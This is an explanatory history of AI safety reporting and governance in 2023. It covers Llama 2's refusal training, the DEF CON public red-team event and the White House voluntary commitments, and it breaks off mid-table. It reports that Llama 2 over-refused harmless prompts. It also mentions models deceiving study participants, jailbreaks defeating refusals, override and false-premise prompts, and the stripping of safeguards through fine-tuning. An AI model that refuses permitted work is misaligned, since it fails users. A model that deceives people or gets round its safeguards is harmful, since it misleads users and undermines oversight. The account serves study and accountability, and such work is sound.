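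In *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic promised to publish model cards with all future releases. Because Claude 2.1 used the same base model as Claude 2, Anthropic added an appendix to the existing card. In it, Anthropic reported a few updated tests of honesty and described the model as otherwise much the same. This was a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but readers had to trust Anthropic's judgement that the earlier safety results still applied.

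xAI reported no safety results at all. According to its card, early users had tried out a version of Grok-1, and this included "adversarial testing", but the card doesn't describe what they tried or found. xAI advertised the chatbot's "rebellious streak", which Meyer (2023), in *xAI's ‘rebellious’ Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans*, called an "awfully strange" first demonstration of the company's work on safe AI.

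Google described a much more elaborate process for Gemini. It listed about 20 types of harm, collected prompts likely to cause them, and trained the model on safer answers, using a method loosely based on Constitutional AI. It reported that this had dealt with "a majority" of the harmful text cases it had identified in Gemini Pro, the mid-sized version, but didn't give a count. It did give figures for factual accuracy, reporting that training reduced the share of Pro's answers that contained errors from 7.9% to 3.4% on one set of questions.

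The December report also mentions ongoing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, but gives no results. Google wrote that outside groups had tested its models and reported to Google DeepMind, its AI division, but it did not name the groups or publish their findings. It also wrote model cards for "internal documentation", although Mitchell and colleagues had proposed such cards to inform people outside the company.

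Google promised to add detail before it made Ultra generally available, and it did expand the report. The results it added included the following:

- **Cyberattacks:** Ultra solved some entry-level hacking exercises, but all the models struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning.
- **Deception:** the models deceived or influenced some participants in studies, with mixed results overall.
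- **Autonomous replication:** agents built on Pro and Ultra were not close to completing most of the relevant tasks.
- **Weapons:** experts assessed answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

In the expanded report, Google still described offering Ultra to developers as a future step, so developers could read these results before building on the model. Google had already put Gemini Pro into Bard in December, so people were using that version before they could read the results.

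### The first LLaMA and its leak

On 24 February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly, and Meta could not recall them.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. They also criticised the model's lack of protections. For example, they said LLaMA would write a message in which a fraudster posed as someone's son and asked for money, whereas ChatGPT refused.

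Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses. This time it also offered Llama 2-Chat, a version trained to refuse harmful requests. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama 2* that openness would let many more people find and fix the models' faults, spread expertise beyond the largest companies and save others the cost of training. Meta published a policy that prohibited harmful uses but had little means of enforcing it.

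Meta delayed the release of one version, a model with 34 billion weights, because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. This is a rare example from 2023 of a company publicly linking a delay to unfinished safety testing.

### How Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse

In the first of three parts of Llama 2-Chat's safety training, annotators wrote prompts that they thought might lead the model to behave unsafely, along with the answers it should give, and the model learned to imitate those answers. After a few thousand examples, Meta found that the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so it stopped collecting written answers and switched to comparisons of answers.

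For the comparisons, annotators wrote a risky prompt, read several of the model's answers and picked the safest. Meta used their choices to train a reward model for safety, separate from the one for helpfulness. Separate models help because the two aims can conflict, since a refusal may be both the safest answer and the least helpful. Meta then used reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had with InstructGPT, to train the chatbot to give answers that scored well.

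The third part was context distillation. Meta placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt, which tended to produce a safer answer. It then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Because this sometimes made good answers vague, Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

Meta also tested whether more safety training would make the model less helpful. It trained six versions with the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples but different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. Safety scores rose sharply and average helpfulness stayed the same. Meta computed both scores with its own reward models, so the finding depends on how accurate those models were.

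The extra safety data made the model refuse harmless requests more often, though it still wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness test. It wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, took part in Meta's red teaming. Meta tracked how often their prompts produced a violation. For the smallest model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 such prompts per person per hour over several rounds. Meta also tested whether the models could help people make weapons, but reported only that the findings were "marginal" and that it had dealt with them.

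### How people rated Llama 2's safety

For its main safety comparison, Meta collected 1,974 adversarial prompts, of which 1,351 were single requests and 623 were longer conversations. Three people rated each response on a scale from 1, a severe safety violation, to 5, no violation and very helpful. A response counted as a violation if a majority of them rated it 1 or 2. The raters' agreement score for Llama 2-Chat was 0.92 out of a possible 1.

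| Model | Meta's account of its violation rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | Comparable to or lower than the others |
| ChatGPT and Falcon | Next |
| MPT and Vicuna | Highest |

Meta showed the violation rates in a bar chart and did not print the percentages in the text. It explained that Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, usually answered in one or two sentences, which made its answers less likely to be harmful but also less helpful. As a result, Falcon's average rating was 3.88, against 4.45 for the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, although their violation rates looked similar. Llama 2-Chat did relatively poorly on medical, financial and legal advice, sometimes because it did not mention that it was not a professional.

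Meta urged caution about the comparison, with good reason. It wrote the prompts and tested in English. The raters applied Meta's content standards, which it said were "likely to be biased" towards its own model. A rival model that followed different rules on, say, medical advice could lose points for doing so.

*Do-Not-Answer* (2023) provides a partial outside check on Meta's claim that its chatbot, Llama 2, rarely gave harmful answers. The researchers gave six chatbots 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline, and three annotators judged the responses. They found 3 harmful responses from Llama 2, 14 from ChatGPT, 16 from Claude, 23 from GPT-4, 52 from Vicuna and 85 from the Chinese model ChatGLM2. These results support Meta's claim, though the researchers thought Llama 2 might be less helpful as a result of its caution.

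On the same test, GPT-4 did slightly worse than ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI had reported an 82% improvement over GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the free ChatGPT. The two results do not contradict each other, because the prompts, the grading rules and probably the model versions differed. But they show how much a company's safety figures can depend on its choice of test.

### What open weights let people check and remove

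Researchers can also test closed models, as *Do-Not-Answer* did with three of them, but open weights let them do more. They can keep an exact copy of the model and repeat a test years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. They can study the model's internal workings and train it further. They can also compare the chatbot with the base model Meta made it from, which outsiders could not do with GPT-4.

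Meta's own comparison shows how much the safeguards depended on fine-tuning. On ToxiGen, a public test of hateful language, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chatbot fine-tuned from it. Meta chose not to filter toxic material aggressively from the training data, partly because this might also have removed text about some groups of people. It advised developers to add safeguards before using the base model in a product.

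Someone who wanted a model without trained refusals could therefore download the base model. A user could also retrain the chatbot, and later research suggests this can weaken its safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes an example of a model that switched from a safe answer to an unsafe one after ordinary fine-tuning. In other examples, the retrained model became incoherent, which made it hard to judge whether its answers were safe.

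Closed models kept their filters and monitoring, but their trained refusals were not secure either. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University easily defeated the refusals of advanced models in 2023.

### The public test at DEF CON

In August 2023, members of the public could test several companies' models at a single event at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post for the White House science office, called it the first public red-teaming event for such models.

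The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, with some participation from Microsoft, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. CyberScoop reported that the companies agreed to take part only after the White House became involved, and that the final report would probably not compare their models.

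*Generative Red Team Challenge*, which gives the organisers' first figures, reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. They could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a law. Participants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. The graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%.

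The organisers had planned to publish a full report in February 2024, but it appeared in April, almost eight months after the event. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) gave these success rates:

| Challenge | Submissions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Get the model to make a mathematical error | 76% |
| Get it to invent a place | 61% |
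| Get it to give false legal information | 45% |
| Show that it overcorrects for bias | 40% |
| Get it to call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Get it to excuse human rights violations | 20% |

More than half of the submissions also succeeded in the two challenges that involved obtaining a hidden card number or administrator access to a fictitious company's network. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a familiar trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Including a false assumption in a question worked better. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore.

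Like OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult requests, these percentages do not measure how often chatbots fail in normal use. Participants also submitted only the conversations in which they thought they had caused a failure. Some grading was debatable. CyberScoop reported that judges disagreed about whether it counted as a failure when a model stated that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions.

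The results also cannot show which companies had the best safeguards. According to the report's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with additional safeguards. The report's authors included employees of Google and Cohere, and the companies involved could review it before publication, although the authors described their analysis as independent. The organisers made the conversations available to researchers, but without labels identifying the company behind each model.

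## The charge that AI companies were ungoverned, and the replies, March to October 2023

In the months after GPT-4's release, critics often complained that nobody governed the companies building such models. Some meant that no law bound the companies. Others accepted that the companies had internal checks but thought competition overrode them. Critics also complained that outsiders could not verify the companies' safety claims. These complaints need different evidence, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

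### "No law bound the companies"

Eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if developers did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. The institute said in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

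The signatories objected above all to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". They wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts to audit compliance. They also wanted governments to create AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make companies liable for harm. OpenAI had recently written that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had arrived.

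OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune reported on the letter, and no major developer announced a pause. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its demand that systems be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" was hard to act on because the signatories did not specify what evidence would meet that standard.

On 16 May, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had supported the pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened with a recording of a speech written by ChatGPT and read by other software that imitated his voice. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media, and that the law should require AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. The Senate Judiciary Committee's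 *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the official transcript.

Altman agreed that governments needed to intervene. He suggested that the United States consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applicants might have to test it for bias under her approach, whereas the model's developer might need a licence before any bank could use it under Altman's. Several senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

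The most careful statement of this version of the charge came in October from 24 researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), compared AI with medicines, finance and nuclear energy, and found "no comparable governance frameworks" for it. The researchers feared that AI developers, like manufacturers that save money by releasing waste into rivers, would keep the profits and leave society to deal with the harm. They wanted regulators to have access to advanced models before release, and to require developers to register their models and report incidents. Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to make detailed "if-then" commitments, specifying what safety measures they would take if they found particular dangerous capabilities.

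*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the version that *Science* published in May 2024, softened the charge. It called governance frameworks for AI "far less developed" than those for other technologies and credited governments with useful first steps, but said the plans still fell far short.

### "Internal checks gave way to competition"

On 6 March 2023, a month after it launched Bing Chat, Microsoft told the remaining members of its ethics and society team that it was eliminating the team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022.

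Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the October cut. In it, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, told the team that Microsoft's leaders were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said much of the team would move to other parts of the company because of that pressure. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined.

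The team had also warned about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Given an artist's name and a medium, it produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists or creating a marketplace for them. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

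Microsoft replied that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. It still had an Office of Responsible AI, which wrote its internal rules, and Platformer counted three groups still working on the subject. John Montgomery had described the earlier cut as a way to move more of the work into the product teams. That could be an improvement, since a specialist who works with engineers every day may influence them more than a central office can, but the specialist may also answer to a manager who wants to launch the product. Microsoft's statement included no staff numbers that would let outsiders judge whether its total effort had grown.

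The evidence about Google came from *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Love and Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg article that Insurance Journal reprinted. The article drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Before Google launched its chatbot Bard in March, it asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on how to land a plane would often have led to a crash. In February, nearly 7,000 employees viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard.

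According to the employees, Google's leaders had declared a "code red" in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, and become more willing to take risks. Google scored products on their readiness for release in several categories. Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance work, told her team that products still needed to score 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness. In March, members of her team submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled them.

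Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors. Two others said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except those for Google Cloud and for sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

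Both articles relied partly on unhappy employees, and neither established how often reviewers had delayed a product. But the companies confirmed many of the important facts. Microsoft did eliminate the team, and Google's senior leaders did approve Bard after reviewers had advised against it. The recording is especially strong evidence because in it an executive gives speed as the reason for breaking up the team. Former directors of OpenAI later made related claims about that company.

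Some executives defended early release as testing. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told Axios in February 2023 that a company can't perfect a product in a laboratory and has to "test it with people", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Public use does reveal faults that staff miss, but Google's staff had found Bard's dangerous advice before the launch.

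### "No outsider could verify anything"

Marcus told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He saw little reason to trust them when so much money was at stake, and wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, in something like a clinical trial. He also wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, so that scientists could tell whether it included the answers to a test.

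At the same hearing, Altman said that OpenAI engaged outside experts for "independent audits" before releasing any new system. OpenAI's own publications supported a weaker claim. In March it had only committed to independent auditing, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not tested the version of GPT-4 that was released. Altman may have counted the work of ARC or the outside red teamers as an audit, and no agreed standard ruled this out.

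In *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, distinguished between audits by a company's own staff, by contractors the company hires, and by people with no contract with the company, such as journalists and academics. It found that firms were already selling audits of algorithms although nobody had settled how to conduct them or which harms to look for. A company that controls access to its data can reject researchers it dislikes, call their requests too burdensome or demand to review their findings before publication.

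Taken literally, this version of the charge was too strong, because anyone could send prompts to a public chatbot. *Do-Not-Answer* compared six chatbots this way. But outsiders could not check what the companies kept private, including the training data of closed models, the questions in their internal tests and the reasoning behind their release decisions.

AI Now preferred inspections by regulators to more auditing, because regulators can demand evidence and compare it with a clear legal standard. It argued that audits can become a box-ticking exercise, and that giving researchers access to data leaves the job of finding harm to people with far less money than the companies. In August 2023 it joined two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, in proposing *Zero Trust AI Governance*, under which companies would have to prove at every stage that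 their systems are not harmful.

The US government could not verify much either. When seven companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in July, the White House admitted it had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*. In September 2026, Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, was still calling for oversight that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission", according to AI Now's *Related Press*.

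### What 51 experts thought companies should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on how "AGI labs" should manage the risks of their most powerful models. AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks). In the paper, these included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

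Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 people to take the survey and received 51 responses (55.4%) between 26 April and 8 May. About half of the respondents worked at the companies the survey covered. Respondents rated 50 statements about what these companies should do, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and the average rating was 1.39. For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. Schuett and colleagues also looked for public information about whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already followed the practices. Setting the two side by side shows that companies did not always visibly do what the experts supported:

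| Practice | Average rating | What Schuett and colleagues found about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 | Companies already did this |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | All three were working on such tests |
| Commission outside audits before release | 1.8 | OpenAI planned to; no similar statement from the other two |
| Commission outside red teams | 1.8 | Red teaming was common at all three |
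| Report safety incidents | 1.7 | No public information on how far companies did this |
| Assess risks before training | 1.6 | No public information |
| Have an emergency response plan | 1.6 | No public information |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 | None seemed to have one |
| Have a board committee on risk | 1.4 | None seemed to have one |

The least popular idea, with an average score of 0.4, was that a company should notify its competitors before releasing a powerful model. Respondents were also lukewarm about notifying a government (0.9) and about not releasing models much more capable than any existing one (0.6).

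Company employees gave higher ratings overall than the other groups, averaging 1.54 compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. The researchers found this difference statistically significant, but they treated all the ratings as independent, though each person gave dozens, so the result is less certain than it looks. Employees gave lower ratings than others to some of the practices that would constrain companies most. They averaged 1.4 for pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 among everyone else, and 0.5 for notifying a government before release, compared with 1.5 among academics. With so few respondents, neither gap was statistically significant.

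The survey is good evidence that many specialists, including people inside the companies, thought these practices reasonable. That makes it harder for a company to dismiss the practices as demands from uninformed critics. The survey does not show that any company followed them, because respondents gave their own views on what companies should do.

The statements were also broad. "Commission external red teams" could mean hiring two consultants for an afternoon or 50 experts for six months, and respondents might have disagreed if asked to choose. The survey didn't specify when companies should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of the following year and others of a more distant future. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged both problems and said they had probably favoured experts they already knew. Two of the respondents, Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield, later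 co-wrote the October paper, so the two works are not entirely independent evidence of expert opinion.

### How well the replies answered the charge

Some laws already applied to the companies. In February 2023, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, accusing it of improperly using more than 12 million images, Platformer noted. Australia's competition regulator had already investigated the algorithms of the travel website Trivago. Some of the industry's strongest critics wanted to begin with existing law. Accountable Tech's *In the News* lists anti-discrimination, consumer-protection and competition law among the rules that the Zero Trust proposal urged governments to apply.

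This reply refutes the literal claim that no law bound the companies, but not the narrower claim by Bengio and colleagues that AI had nothing comparable to the regulation of medicines. A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market until its maker provides evidence that it is safe. The laws that applied to chatbots mostly allowed someone to act after a company had broken a rule or caused harm.

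The companies could also point to their internal processes. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, and Google had reviewers, scores and a route for taking concerns to senior leaders. This is a good reply to the claim that the companies had no checks, but it is less convincing against the charge that the checks gave way to competition, because Google's executives launched Bard despite a warning from the review process. Their decision may have been sensible if the added safeguards worked, but Google's response to Bloomberg included no evidence that they did. The reply also doesn't show how outsiders could verify the checks, since the public learned about the reviewers' objections to Bard from people who spoke to journalists.

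Another reply was that warnings about catastrophe were exaggerated. Bloomberg reported that some in the field saw executives' talk of uncontrollable AI as marketing that drew attention away from everyday harms. If catastrophe was unlikely, the case for an emergency pause was much weaker, and so was part of the case for new laws on the most capable models. But the complaints about internal checks and verification did not depend on catastrophe, since a chatbot that gives scuba divers dangerous advice is a problem even if AI never threatens humanity. Bengio and colleagues rejected the choice between present and future harms, arguing that they often have similar causes and solutions.

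Finally, opponents of strict regulation argued that it would protect the market leaders. A large developer can more easily afford the lawyers and testers needed for a licence than a start-up or a university can. Altman, the leading advocate of licensing at the Senate hearing, was open to this charge because he ran the company behind ChatGPT. He answered, GeekWire reported, that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Bengio and colleagues likewise wanted to spare small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy.

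Such a threshold would protect most small developers, but not a newcomer that wanted to compete directly with OpenAI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had the opposite worry. She said that whenever OpenAI called for regulation, it added a qualifier that excluded the products it was already selling.

The argument about market leaders is an objection to licensing, so it bears only on whether and how governments should fill the legal gap. It does not show that there was no gap, that internal checks were strong or that outsiders could verify the companies' claims. It is also weaker against some of the critics' other proposals, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report serious incidents, which would cost a small developer much less than a licence.

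## The White House commitments of July 2023 and how well companies kept them

While senators were still discussing licences for AI developers, the Biden administration asked the leading companies for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September (White House fact sheet, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of whether the companies kept their commitments.

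### The eight promises

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full July text. In plain words, the companies promised to do the following:

| Subject | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outside experts red-team major new models before release |
| Sharing information | Join or set up a forum on safety, and work towards telling other companies and governments about dangers and ways around safeguards |
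| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff |
| Reports from outsiders | Offer prizes or payments to people who find faults |
| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, and tools to recognise them |
| Public reporting | Publish each significant new model's abilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety test results |
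| Research on social risks | Study bias and privacy, protect children and strengthen their trust and safety teams |
| Public benefit | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about AI |

The promise on testing is the most specific. It lists five subjects that deserve "significant attention": weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and social harms such as discrimination. But it specifies no minimum number of testers or hours, and no result that should stop a release. A company could find a serious danger, report it and launch the model anyway without clearly breaking the promise.

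The companies also kept some discretion over what to publish, promising to report their tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as was responsible. This is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous, but each company decided when the exception applied. Axios noted that the commitments left out several disputed subjects, including disclosure of training data, payment for copyrighted work and the effect of AI on jobs.

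The publicity made some promises sound broader than they were. Axios reported that the companies would mark AI-generated text as well as images, but the commitments themselves cover only "audio or visual content". Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this a missed opportunity in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), because the most powerful systems mostly produced text. Withers also warned that people can usually defeat such marks, for example by paraphrasing the text.

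The administration's summary also said companies should release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole" because it allowed a company to publish its weights on purpose. Meta had released Llama 2 three days before the announcement, and Scharre noted that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 model appeared online within a day.

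### Which models the promises covered

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the models that a new one would have to surpass. The companies therefore did not promise to test or report on the models that people were already using.

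The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) used a different threshold for the companies that signed in September. Their promises covered any generative model more powerful overall than the best one the same company had already made.

The difference in wording matters most for companies whose models are weaker than the leader's. Suppose Inflection, which signed in July, and Cohere, which signed in September, each released a model that was better than its own previous one but weaker than GPT-4. Cohere's promise to red-team would cover its model, but Inflection's would not. Under the July wording, some of the September companies might never have built a model that the promises covered.

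The September text was weaker in other ways. Companies had to consider the five testing subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The promises on testing and information sharing also became subject to privacy laws, other regulations and the companies' contracts. Some of this is reasonable, since a tool that only summarises sales calls may not need to be tested for whether it can help with nuclear weapons. But a company now had to judge which risks were relevant before it tested for them, and tests sometimes reveal abilities that a developer didn't expect.

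Both versions also leave the meaning of "current" unclear. If it refers to the date of signing, the promises would cover nearly every leading model of the following years. If the standard rises with each new release, a July signatory whose new models never surpassed the best one already released would never have to apply the promises to them. Neither text defines "overall more powerful" or specifies who should decide whether a model qualifies.

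Both versions also leave out specialised systems that are dangerous in one field but less capable overall. Withers gave the example of an AI drug-discovery tool that researchers reversed to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool would not count as more powerful overall than GPT-4. Tim Fist of CNAS thought it would be nearly impossible to get voluntary promises from everyone able to build specialised systems, whereas the seven July companies included most of those able to build the most advanced general ones. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, also considered the explicit focus on frontier models notable.

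### Promises without a monitor

The administration assigned no one to check whether the companies kept their promises. Axios found no measures for judging success, and the White House could not say when companies would report on their progress or when outsiders would check it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center made the same complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and called on Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules.

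Fist welcomed the commitments but wanted a way for companies to prove they had met them. Fist thought security was a good example, because a company can have a policy on paper that would not stop a capable thief. Outsiders would find it hard to assess a promise to "invest in" security, which a company can easily keep in some form.

Both signatories and critics described the commitments as a beginning. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, called them a "small but positive first step", and OpenAI called them an important one, according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. Scharre said they had to lead to binding regulation. The administration agreed in its document that AI would need new laws and enforcement, and the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covered largely the same issues. Axios wrote that the promises might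 instead give opponents of stricter laws a reason to delay them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Membership gave the companies a way to keep their promise to join or set up a forum for sharing safety methods and information about risks.

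The Forum has published technical reports, partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments, including those developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its members advise on these reports, which makes sense because they have the most experience testing frontier models, but it also means that the companies help write the guidance on how to keep their own promises.

A forum can improve safety without telling the public much. A company that discovers a new way around its safeguards may privately warn a competitor, even though it would never publish the details. But outsiders cannot judge from a membership list how often companies share such warnings or how useful they are. The White House also had not made the Forum responsible for checking its members' conduct.

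### What journalists found after one year

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, reporting to the public and helping outsiders report faults. The article relied on the companies' brief replies and on comments from outside researchers, so it is better evidence of what the companies said they had done than of how well they had done it.

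One of those researchers was Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan who studies AI and democracy. She thought that companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI and that the United States needed regulation, according to *Hickok*, an article from the university (Hindi, 2024).

A second check, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, looked more closely at what counted as keeping a promise. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies, said most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people to report faults, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks and cases where someone got a model to help with misuse. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was worded so vaguely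 that even a programme with many such exclusions arguably met it.

Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves. A Meta spokesperson said the company tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which a model might need before it could copy itself. Such tests may be a reasonable substitute when a model is weak, since a model that cannot break into a computer is less likely to spread without permission. But the companies had explicitly promised to give significant attention to self-replication, and Meta confirmed that it had no specific test for it.

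Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing of its new model, GPT-4o, in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. Even if this account is accurate, OpenAI may have kept its promise, because the commitments required testing but set no minimum length for it.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

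Wang and colleagues scored every signatory. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, each based on wording from the White House text. A company received one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. They based their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an October 2023 scorecard by some of the same researchers.

The researchers assessed each of 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 judgements in all. They collected policies, research papers, model cards, blog posts and other material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They also used an AI search service to look for documents they had missed. They left out news reports, leaks and outside analyses. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its leading model at the end of 2024.

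The companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of a product, but the White House did not say what that meant. Wang and colleagues' indicator for this promise required a company to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Two of the researchers independently scored each company and supported each score with a source and a quotation. All four authors discussed any disagreements and settled on a score.

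Only Google and Inflection received the point. Their documents described safety assessments before a model's launch and said the teams could use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies received zero because the researchers had not found enough public evidence, so their teams may still have had such authority.

Google's point also shows a drawback of relying only on companies' own documents. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Google launched Bard after members of its AI governance team advised against it. Those reviewers were not necessarily the trust and safety team, but the episode is relevant to how much authority Google gave its safety staff. The study's rules prevented it from affecting the score.

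### The results

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four:

| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
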